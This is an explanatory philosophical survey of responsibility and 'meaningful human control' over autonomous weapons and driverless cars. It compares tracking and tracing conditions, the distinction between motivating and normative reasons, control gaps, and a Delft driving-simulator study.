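If commanders have to answer for risks, we need to know which risks they may take. Simpson and Müller begin with ordinary engineering, where a bridge must withstand certain loads and temperatures, but not everything that could happen to it. They call the required degree of reliability its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because making it stronger would have wasted resources needed elsewhere.

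With some products, a single failure doesn't tell us whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller discuss the malaria drug mefloquine and suppose that the standard allows it to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. If Andy hallucinates after taking it, we need to know how many other patients did too before we can tell whether the drug meets that standard. The company is responsible either way, since it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, and it may owe Andy compensation, but nobody is to blame if the drug meets the standard.

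A careful commander is in much the same position as this company. Simpson and Müller would not blame her for a wrongful strike if the weapon met its tolerance level and she used it only in the conditions the army had approved it for. If she used it in other conditions, she would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Governments have to set the level and test weapons against it, and engineers have to build weapons that meet it.

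Civilians on the other side never agreed to bear this risk, so the level of risk has to be one that we could justify to them. Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapons must put these civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the remaining risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might collapse and drown the villagers, but they are better off with it if they were more likely to drown in a flood without it.

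Fewer deaths are not enough, because the risk might be distributed unfairly. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose among several policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
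| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than if the government had done nothing. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to G, because the army's own soldiers no longer face any risk in combat and the civilians on the other side face less than they did. Policy H would be fairer, but they think no version of the technology could achieve it.

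This argument works only if the civilians are safer, and that depends on more than the weapon's error rate. Suppose human crews make wrongful strikes in 3 per cent of engagements and the hypothetical weapon in 2 per cent. Over 50 engagements, we would expect 1.5 wrongful strikes from the crews and one from the weapon. But an army that no longer risks its own soldiers may fight more often. If it sends the weapon into 200 engagements instead of 50, we would expect four wrongful strikes, and the civilians are worse off. A commander who orders one patrol has little control over how often the army fights, so the people who decide the number of patrols must also answer for the risk.

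## Systems that track human reasons

Robust tracking control depends only on whether an outcome follows the commander's order. A weapon can meet that standard even if it cannot distinguish soldiers from children. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, propose instead that a machine is under human control only if what it does depends on the reasons people have for and against doing it.

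They wanted to explain the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, had proposed the principle that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many scholars and officials agreed. But nobody had explained in detail what such control was, so the principle was of little use to an engineer who had to design a weapon that complied with it.

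A person's presence alone is not enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but may know nothing about the target. Someone may also strongly influence what a system does without understanding its capabilities. Passing a law that names a responsible officer does not help either. If she lacked the knowledge and opportunity that criminal responsibility usually requires, convicting her would be unfair, and a court might refuse to do so.

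### The machine as part of the decision

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control concerns the process in one person's mind that leads to an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven broaden the process to include things outside that person's mind. Some philosophers hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain, for instance into a notebook that someone uses instead of memory. Similarly, the process that leads to a strike may include sensors, software and a weapon as well as the people who plan the mission. We can then ask whether the whole process would have led to a different action if the reasons had been different, as we asked about the fan who went to the game.

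One attraction of a theory that makes responsibility depend on responsiveness to reasons is that a process can be responsive to reasons even if part of it is a machine. Some philosophers think instead that people are responsible only because they have a special power to escape the causes that act on them. No machine has that power, so on their view handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility for it.

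We can apply the test without believing that a drone is part of anyone's mind, but we have to decide what counts as part of the process, much as Fischer had to decide which mechanism to hold fixed. Suppose a weapon cannot recognise a white flag, but an officer watches its camera and can call it back. Together they respond to a surrender, though the weapon alone does not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators and their screens as part of the system, so they would assess the weapon and the officer together. If the radio link fails during the mission, the system loses one of its parts, and the weapon may no longer be under human control, even if it was at takeoff.

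### Two tracking relations

To say what responsiveness requires, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to Nozick's conditions for knowledge. Suppose that a soldier uses a system, M, to find out whether there are children at a target. The first relation connects the facts with what the system registers:

1. If there were no children at the target and the soldier used M to settle the question, M would not register any.
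2. If there were children at the target and the soldier used M to settle the question, M would register them.

These are sensitivity and adherence, with the machine as the method. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the beliefs of the system's users to follow the facts. But a weapon that has lost contact with its base does not give anyone a belief about the target, so only the weapon's own representation can follow the facts.

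The second relation connects reasons with behaviour. What the system does has to vary with the moral reasons that the relevant humans have for or against doing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not write this relation as a pair of conditionals, but in the same form it would be:

3. If the relevant human moral reasons counted against the attack, the system would not attack.
4. If they supported the attack, the system would attack.

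Suppose the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the soldier may regard as legitimate targets. His reasons are then different, so the system should behave differently.

A weapon can fail in either relation. One weapon might have a camera that registers every child, but software that does not use this information to determine whether to fire. Its representations follow the facts, but its behaviour does not follow its representations, so it would kill children it had registered. Another weapon might have strict instructions never to fire when it registers a child, but a camera that mistakes children for adults at dusk. It would also kill children, because its behaviour follows representations that do not follow the facts.

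Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the two relations in a necessary condition for meaningful human control. The system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate the humans from the effects. They do not specify which humans, as long as they are among the people who design, regulate and use the system. They also require that the system be demonstrably responsive, so a weapon that would spare children fails the condition if nobody has evidence that it would.

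They compare a system that fails this condition to a person with a phobia or on a powerful drug. His mind still causes his actions, but he lacks the rational control that would make him responsible. Similarly, a weapon may carry out its tasks efficiently, and even serve a good cause, without being under meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say in a note that, to meet the condition, a system has to respond to the moral and legal reasons that matter where it operates, but needs no general capacity for moral understanding. A weapon could hold fire near children, for example, without understanding why killing them is wrong. They also accept that software may respond to these reasons only with a certain probability, and that someone must then set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it has to be.

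Tracking also depends on what people know about the machine. In another note, they imagine an aircraft fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. The old crew know this, so when the gauge shows 1,100 litres they conclude that they have 1,000. A new crew who had not been told would believe they had 1,100. The needle tracks the fuel equally closely for both crews, but only the old crew's beliefs track it. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether a system meets the condition by examining the machine alone. So their account, unlike Himmelreich's, makes knowledge part of control.

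### Wolves, huskies and snow

A system may give the right answers without responding to the right facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from a study by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a program learned from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies. It classified new photographs correctly, but it had learned to look only at the background, because most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not.

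For the program to track the difference between the animals, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that:

1. when presented with a wolf, it classifies it as a wolf;
2. if it were presented with an animal that is not a wolf, in a great variety of possible situations, it would not classify it as a wolf; and
3. if it were presented with a wolf, in a great variety of possible situations, it would classify it as a wolf.

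The table shows how a program that responds only to snow would classify four photographs.

| Photograph | Classification | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | No, so it fails the second condition |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No, so it fails the third condition |

The program meets the first condition whenever a photograph shows a wolf in snow. If all the test photographs resembled the first two rows, it would classify every one correctly, and its makers might conclude that it could recognise wolves. If they then swapped the backgrounds in 50 of 100 such photographs, it would classify only the other 50 correctly.

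The words "in a great variety of possible situations" make this stricter than sensitivity, which covers only the nearest worlds. Suppose the photographer works in the mountains in winter and photographs his neighbour's husky only in summer. If today's picture had not shown a wolf, it might well have shown the husky on a lawn, and the program would have been right, so it arguably passes Nozick's test. It clearly fails if we also consider huskies in snow. But no classifier would succeed in every situation we can imagine, including complete darkness, so we again have to decide which situations count.

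For example, suppose that on the test range all the soldiers playing enemy fighters carry rucksacks and nobody playing a civilian does. A weapon that had learned to attack people with rucksacks would pass every test, but in use it would also attack children carrying rucksacks to school. Its earlier attacks would have matched its commander's reasons only because fighters and rucksacks had always appeared together.

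### Someone who understands and is answerable

Even if a weapon tracks reasons well, it may be that nobody understands it, or that everyone who does regards it as someone else's business. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore add a second necessary condition, which they call tracing. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must:

- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
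- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that other people may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

They adapt this from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people take responsibility for the mechanism that leads to their actions. Someone who makes an important decision by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result, because she knew what she was relying on and that others would hold her responsible. A commander who relies on a weapon should be in the same position.

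They also draw on the case of the drunk driver, whose responsibility goes back to his own earlier choice. With complex machines, many people may have made the earlier choices. Modern airliners have a system that steers them away from other aircraft, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, though they can override it. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check before take-off that the equipment will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he doesn't and later cannot avoid a collision, he may be responsible for it. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of the checking, so they may be responsible if they did it badly. Designers must not make such checks unduly difficult.

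The same person has to meet both conditions (a) and (b). Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for how anyone uses it, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the two groups have all the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but nobody has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

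The case identifies a real danger, but it is less clear that it fails the condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it. The programmers could easily work out that people might blame them for keeping quiet about the weapon's limits. If so, they are "in a position to understand" that they are answerable, and they meet both parts of the condition. For the case to fail, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must require the programmers to be actually aware of their responsibility. But then people could avoid responsibility by never thinking about it. Fischer and Ravizza have the same problem with Phil, the philosopher who talks himself out of believing that he is responsible.

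Someone may still be responsible for the resulting deaths. Somebody decided how much training the commanders would get, and somebody approved the weapon for use by people who did not understand it. If those decisions were negligent, the people who made them are to blame, just as bad inspectors are to blame for an air accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this, since they want someone in the chain to be both able and motivated to prevent the harm, and do not regard tracing mainly as a way to find a culprit. Their example has no such person, even if someone is later found to be at fault.

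### Verdicts on weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics of autonomous weapons that a robot of their time would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack unsupervised in an unstructured environment, such as most present-day battlefields. To track the reasons of the people behind it, the weapon would have to respond to the requirements of the law of war, including that an attack be necessary and that the harm to civilians not be out of proportion to the military gain. It would also have to notice the facts that determine whether an attack meets these requirements. Telling soldiers from civilians would not be enough, because some civilians appear to have joined the fighting.

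Their verdict dates from 2018 and depends on what machines can do and where they operate. People can improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings as well as by improving the machine. A self-driving car that cannot safely deal with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Wood's proposal to send an anti-tank weapon over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home, also simplifies the surroundings.

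Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this, because a person can control something from far away and long in advance. Here they agree with Roorda, who argued in 2016 that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons are sufficient. According to them, Roorda argues that commanders who follow the procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and that a commander who uses it anywhere else is culpable for that decision, so we know whom to hold responsible.

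They think this relies too much on the commander, because a procedure can require her to assess a weapon even if she isn't able to. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists questions a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous drone, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. The commander may not have the training to answer such questions, in which case she fails part (a) of the tracing condition. She may also fail part (b), since people who rely on computers for their decisions tend to feel less responsible for the results.

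This is a good objection to the claim that current procedures are enough, but not to Roorda's general approach. An army could teach its commanders what its weapons can do and forbid them to use any weapon they had not learned about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend much the same, but they differ from Roorda over how much has to change before commanders can do what the procedures require.

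Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's most surprising verdict is that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if it cannot comply with the law of war. In their example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply, but she uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. The weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, although they are bad ones, and she understands both the weapon and her own position. Meaningful human control therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. A benefit of this verdict is that the commander cannot excuse a war crime by pointing out that her weapon was unable to recognise civilians.

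The verdict that the weapon meets the tracking condition is hard to reconcile with the condition's wording. The condition refers to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*, and these surely include the lives of the civilians, whether or not the commander cares about them. The weapon therefore fails the condition if we read it literally. To accept the verdict, we have to take "relevant" to mean something like "relevant to the people who deployed the weapon", which makes the condition much less demanding than it first appears.

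### What official texts require

Official texts describe the human role in other terms. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Experts from the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. Their chair told a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. He added that people must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which resembles part (a) of the tracing condition. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls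 for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Turkey stated, in a transcript published by the United Nations, that it does not read "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that when the convention's review conference ended on 21 November, the member countries had agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding.

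### The two definitions compared

Himmelreich presents his definition as an alternative to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. Both definitions are meant to identify a relation that helps make people responsible. He describes theirs as "morally demanding" for the weapon, which must respond to moral reasons, and his own as "modally demanding" for the commander, because the outcome has to follow her order across a range of possible situations.

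The two accounts differ less sharply than this suggests. The wolf and husky conditions also cover a great variety of possible situations, so the account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is modally demanding too. And Himmelreich's definition requires very little of the commander herself, who only has to be able to give an order. Whether the strike then follows depends mostly on the weapon. Himmelreich means that it is harder for a commander to count as having control on his definition.

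The table applies both tests to variations on Command 1, in which the commander orders a weapon to bomb a compound. In every row, children sometimes play there, and in all but the third, the commander wants to spare them.

| The weapon and its commander | Does the strike track the order? | Does the weapon track human reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| It always bombs the compound when ordered to, and cannot detect children | Yes | No |
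| It bombs the compound when ordered to, but turns back if it detects children | No | Yes |
| It cannot detect children, and its commander knows this and does not care | Yes | Yes, by the verdict on the unlawful attack |
| Two commanders each order the strike, and the weapon turns back if it detects children | No | Yes |

In the first row, the weapon always does what the commander orders, so she has robust tracking control over the strike. But if children came to the compound after the weapon took off, it would bomb them, which she very much wants to avoid.

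The weapon in the second row is better, but it gives her less robust tracking control over the strike. In some similar situations she gives the order, but the weapon detects children and does not strike, so the order conditional is false. An attack follows less reliably from an order when the weapon responds better to reasons against attacking.

Himmelreich could reply that she controls a different outcome, namely that the weapon flies to the compound and bombs it unless children are there. This outcome tracks her order, and it describes what she wanted better than the strike alone does. It has to include the weapon's deployment because "the compound is bombed unless children are there" could be true without any order, simply because children were there.

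In the fourth row, neither commander has robust tracking control, as with Alvarez and Brandt. The weapon still tracks both commanders' reasons, since both want it to spare children and it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore avoid the overdetermination problem in this case by asking a different question, but their answer does not tell us which commander's order caused the strike.

The views in the first row conflict directly if they concern the same kind of control. Himmelreich holds that a strike's tracking the order is sufficient for the commander to have control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon's tracking human reasons is necessary for control. Together, these conditions imply that whenever a strike tracks an order, the weapon tracks human reasons. The obedient weapon that cannot detect children is a counterexample, so at least one of the two conditions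 must be wrong.

The two definitions agree about some obedient weapons. The weapon in the third row is just as blind to children, but both definitions imply that its commander has control, because the children's safety is not one of her reasons. This is awkward for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because the weapons in the first and third rows could be identical machines on identical missions, yet a callous commander would have control over hers while one who wanted to spare children would not.

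We certainly want to blame the callous commander more. But a reckless commander might hope that her weapon will spare children although she knows that it probably cannot detect them. Her weapon does not respond to her reasons, so by the tracking condition it is outside meaningful human control. If responsibility required such control, her hope would excuse her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can avoid this conclusion by treating her like the drunk driver. She controlled the decision to send the weapon, and her responsibility for the deaths traces back to that decision. But then she can be responsible for what a weapon does even if it is not under meaningful human control, so their tracking condition is not necessary for responsibility.

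Ordinary weapons support the same conclusion. An artillery shell in the air will not turn aside for children, yet Sparrow and almost everyone else would hold the officer responsible for firing it. One could fairly reply that the shell is not a decision-making system, and that the system here consists of the officer, the observers and the gun crew, who do respond to reasons until they fire. But a drone that flies to a fixed compound and bombs it is similar to a very slow shell. The important difference is that a shell lands within a minute or two, while the officer's information is still fresh, whereas a great deal can change at a compound during a flight of several hours.

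Responsiveness to reasons is therefore more plausible as a condition for using a weapon than as a condition for being responsible for what it does. The longer a weapon operates without human supervision, the more it needs to be able to detect when the reasons for an attack have disappeared. Himmelreich seems to have such a division in mind when he says that the two conceptions of control complement each other. His is about a person's control over an outcome, and the other is about whether a whole system is fit to act for people.

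The two accounts can be combined in the case of the drone that bombed the surrendering soldiers. On Himmelreich's view, the commander must answer for the risk she took. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it also matters why the drone made its mistake. If it recognises a surrender in nearly all circumstances and failed this once, it may still be above the threshold, and the commander may have a good answer. If it had only learned to hold fire when it saw something white, and these soldiers raised their empty hands, it never tracked surrender. Sparrow's machine, which recognises the surrender and bombs the men anyway, satisfies the first tracking relation but not the second, because no human behind it had a reason to want them dead.

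## Whose reasons count, and how tracking is tested in practice

A weapon usually has a commander, whose reasons are a natural starting point. A car on a public road involves a driver, a manufacturer, a legislature and other road users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the car to respond to the relevant human reasons, but it does not specify whose reasons those are or what the car should do when they conflict.

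Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to answer this for dual-mode vehicles, which sometimes drive themselves and sometimes are driven by a person. They begin with John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology, which divides the driving task into three levels. A driver plans her trip at the strategic level, carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers and brakes at the operational level. Decisions at the higher levels constrain those at the lower ones.

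Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think control would be too easy to have if a person controlled a car whenever it responded to her at any of these levels. Someone who tells her car to take her home and then falls asleep would be in control at the strategic level, though she may have no idea how the car makes its decisions. Software could also be in control in this sense, even though it cannot be responsible for an accident.

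### From values to turns of the wheel

Michon's levels concern only the driver. To include other people, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on the philosophy of action, including its familiar point that one movement can have many explanations. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to be home early so that she can sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Michael Bratman distinguished proximal intentions, which concern what to do now, from distal ones, which belong to longer plans. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are also reasons for action.

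Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. The scale runs from proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake, through plans to distal reasons, such as laws and social values. Distal reasons are usually earlier and more complex, and they affect a car's movements only through more proximal ones. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, and governments express theirs in laws.

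A fatal crash in 2016 shows why a car should respond to more than one part of the scale. A Tesla Model S was in "Autopilot" mode, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the car hit it, killing the driver. The company argued that he had not been supervising the car properly, despite several warnings to take the wheel. If he had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it was responsive to his proximal intentions. But it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely, because it missed the lorry and did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control, if it makes the car better at following people's plans.

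They suggest a simple policy for a car that could identify such reasons:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Suppose Nadia is late for a train when her car, in automated mode, comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The law requires cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room, but there is less than that. The manufacturer has programmed the car to avoid sudden changes of speed because customers dislike them. Nadia presses the accelerator to squeeze past. A moment later the cyclist falls off, and Nadia stamps on the brake. The table lists the reasons with the most distal at the top, assuming that the manufacturer's policy belongs between the law and Nadia's plan.

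| Reason | What it favours behind the cyclist | What it favours when the cyclist falls |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic law | Staying behind | Stopping at once |
| The manufacturer's policy of smooth rides | Slowing down gradually | Slowing down gradually |
| Nadia's plan to catch her train | Overtaking | Driving on |
| Nadia's immediate intention | Overtaking now | Stopping at once |

The rules work well while the car is behind the cyclist. Overtaking would break the law, so the car ignores the accelerator, slows down gradually and follows. When the cyclist falls, Nadia's intention to brake conflicts with the manufacturer's policy, so the first rule excludes it. The car still stops, because the policy in turn conflicts with the law, and nothing is more distal than the law. But if the car's sensors miss the fallen cyclist, as the Tesla's missed the lorry, the car can't detect that the law now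 requires it to stop. It then follows the manufacturer's policy of keeping the ride smooth and ignores Nadia's braking.

A reason's place on the scale depends on how far it is from the car's movements, not on how much it matters. A company's commercial policy may be more distal than a driver's decision to brake, but the policy should not outrank the decision. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the two rules only as an illustration. They say that other policies might give more weight to drivers' freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. The scale helps engineers list the reasons and see where they conflict, but somebody still has to decide which should prevail.

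### What people want and what they have reason to do

The items on this scale are intentions, plans, values and norms. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that none of these is strictly a reason, and that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what a person acts on, and on one influential view it consists of a belief and a desire. For example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

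The difference is more serious in traffic. Suppose a driver signals to change lanes because she believes the next lane is empty, but a motorcyclist is in her blind spot. A car that tracks what motivates her will change lanes, while one that tracks her normative reasons will not. We cannot avoid the choice by looking further along the scale, because both kinds of reason occur at every level. For example, the driver can also be wrong about what is good for her career.

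Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because the condition gets much of its appeal from theories of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. An addict like Jim has a motivating reason whenever he takes his drug, since he wants a certain effect and believes the drug will produce it. He still seems to lack control, because he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it.

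This reading reverses Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon in an unlawful attack. The weapon does not track her normative reasons, so we need another way to show that she is responsible.

Some philosophers hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on her own motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that several of these philosophers mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be a mistake for a car to follow her actual motivations.

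If Veluwenkamp is right, designers cannot discover what a system should do just by asking its users or recording what they do. They have to judge which facts count for and against an action. Steven Umbrello proposed that the heating in a smart home should vary with a resident's moral reasoning. Veluwenkamp replies that it should vary with her reasons instead, because people sometimes reason badly. This is good advice when the facts are plain, as they are with the motorcyclist, but it is riskier when people disagree about them. If a heating system overrides a resident who has chosen to save money by keeping her home cool, it replaces her judgement with that of a designer, who may also reason badly.

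### One pedestrian and two people with reasons to stop

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless taxi and the taxi stops. The operator has set it to stop for pedestrians because she does not want to hurt anyone, and the manufacturer has programmed it to do the same because the legislature requires it. If the operator had not cared, the taxi would still have stopped because of the law, and if there had been no such law, it would still have stopped because of the operator. Its behaviour does not vary with the operator's reasons alone or the legislature's alone, so both are in the same position as Alvarez and Brandt, the two commanders who ordered the same strike.

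This problem arises for motivating reasons because the operator could lose her concern for pedestrians while the legislature kept its own. The normative reason, that someone is in the road, is the same fact for both, so we cannot remove it for the operator and keep it for the legislature. The taxi stops when someone is in the road and otherwise drives on, so it tracks the normative reasons of both. Unfortunately, it also tracks those of a shopkeeper across the street, who has just as much reason to want the pedestrian to live.

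Veluwenkamp develops this into an argument about responsibility. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for everyone alike, and agent-relative if it depends on who someone is. My reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it is that she is *my* mother, and agent-neutral if it is only that the visit would produce happiness. Classical utilitarianism implies that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If so, the operator and the designer have the same moral reasons, and knowing that a taxi tracked them does not help us find out who is responsible for what it did.

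Defenders of the tracking condition could reject utilitarianism and similar theories, but then an engineering standard would depend on a disputed claim in ethics. Or they could return to motivating reasons and look for support outside the theories of individual responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option, which is to use the tracking condition only as a standard for how a system should behave. The tracing condition, which requires someone who understands both the system and their own answerability, would then determine who is responsible.

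Suppose the taxi must track the motivating reasons of at least one relevant human, or of several people together. In one sense, this solves the overdetermination problem. The taxi responds to the operator and the legislature jointly, because it would have driven on if neither had wanted it to stop. That may be enough for deciding whether the taxi is fit to be on the road.

It is not enough to tell us who must answer for an accident. Imagine that an operator and a city council both want a driverless bus to use a street past a school. The operator wants to save electricity, the council wants shorter journeys, and the software chooses the street if either of them asks for it. The bus hits a child there. Each can truthfully say that the bus would have gone that way anyway because of the other's request, but this excuses them no more than it would excuse Alvarez or Brandt.

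A looser requirement can also direct attention to the wrong people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a tired driver, John, who wants to drive past the scene of an accident. His car takes control and pulls over, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and help. The car tracks the reasons of a legislature that obliges drivers to help, and overrides John's. If a lorry then hit the parked car, it would be unfair to blame John, who tried to drive on. The legislature would not necessarily be to blame either, since it only required drivers to stop and help, and somebody else designed the software that chose a dangerous place to stop. To find that person, we need to know how the car came to stop there. We would learn more from a record of the instructions the software acted on than from the fact that its behaviour matched somebody's reasons.

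### Control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) propose that we stop talking about responsibility gaps. They consider the concept incoherent and think it distracts from a more important problem, which they call a control gap. Such a gap exists when an agent has causal control over what happens but lacks the moral control that it ought to have, or at least to imitate. A self-driving taxi in a crowd has a great deal of causal control. If it takes no account of the people around it, there is a control gap, even if nobody is hurt and nobody has anything to answer for.

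Veluwenkamp and Hindriks name four ways to close such gaps: artificial agents might become moral agents, people might have meaningful control over them, engineers might make them safer, or society might control them. Safety measures might work as well as human oversight in some cases. For example, keeping cyclists out of a self-driving car's lane might do as much good as having a driver who is supposed to keep watching.

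The new concept has some advantages. An engineer can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt, whereas a responsibility gap appears only once there is something to be responsible for. The concept also seems to deal with Himmelreich's bear, which kills a hiker and so creates a responsibility gap by his definition. The bear has causal control over what it does, but nobody thinks that it should have moral control, so there is no control gap. (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same term for something narrower. In their sense, the Tesla left a control gap because its driver had stopped steering and the car could not be relied on to get him home safely.)

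*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, however, criticises deflationism, its term for the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. The criticism has some merit. If a taxi kills someone, the relatives will want to know who has to answer to them, and learning that the taxi lacked the moral control it should have had does not help them. The definition also leaves open how much moral control a taxi should have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides the concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Keeping a separate term for each problem seems sensible, because an engineer could close every control gap in a new taxi without settling who must answer for the old one's accidents.

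### Putting tracking to the test

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking with a thermometer. A system's behaviour should vary with the relevant people's reasons as the mercury varies with the temperature of the room. We can test a thermometer by heating the room. The corresponding test for a car would be to change somebody's reasons, keep everything else the same, and see whether the car behaves differently.

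Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also propose four properties that designers can use to check for meaningful human control. One requires the system to have a "moral operational design domain", a set of situations in which it should track the reasons people have set for it. Control and responsibility must pass to humans when the system leaves this domain. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, turned the other three into questions for drivers about whether driver and car understand each other and work together, whether the driver has sufficient control, and whether she feels responsible.

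They put the questions to 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator at Delft. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. Each run was about 1.4 kilometres long and took less than two minutes. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour and had to overtake slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. Each participant drove once without help and eight times with automated steering. In all eight automated runs, the automation behaved as if it had not detected a motorcyclist, so the driver had to step in to prevent a collision.

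On four of the eight runs, the driver and the automation steered at the same time, and each sensed the other's force through the wheel. On the other four, the automation gave way completely once the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again when she had eased off for more than a second. After each run, she rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The more the driver and the automation had worked against each other, the less she tended to feel that the car had understood her intentions. Drivers' comments suggested that they felt less in control when the car seemed unsafe, resisted them or had a different goal, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted.

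These results should help people who design steering systems, but George and colleagues treat them as preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another. A more basic limitation is that the ratings measure what drivers felt, and a car can seem to understand a driver without tracking her reasons. The automation was following a recorded path and could respond only to the force on the wheel, so any driver who thought it understood her plans was mistaken.

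The experiment also varied how driver and car shared control but not what the drivers had reason to do. Researchers could tell half the participants that they are taking an injured passenger to hospital and the other half that they are in no hurry. If the car drove the same way for both groups, it would not be tracking their plans, however highly the participants rated it.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, applies a standard that draws on Michon's levels. A car satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour matches the moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons of people such as the driver. If the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should change lanes in a way that she considers smooth. This makes the condition easier to apply, because researchers can compare what drivers wanted with what they experienced. But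 it mainly tests for motivating reasons, so a car that passes cyclists far too closely may still satisfy a driver in a hurry.

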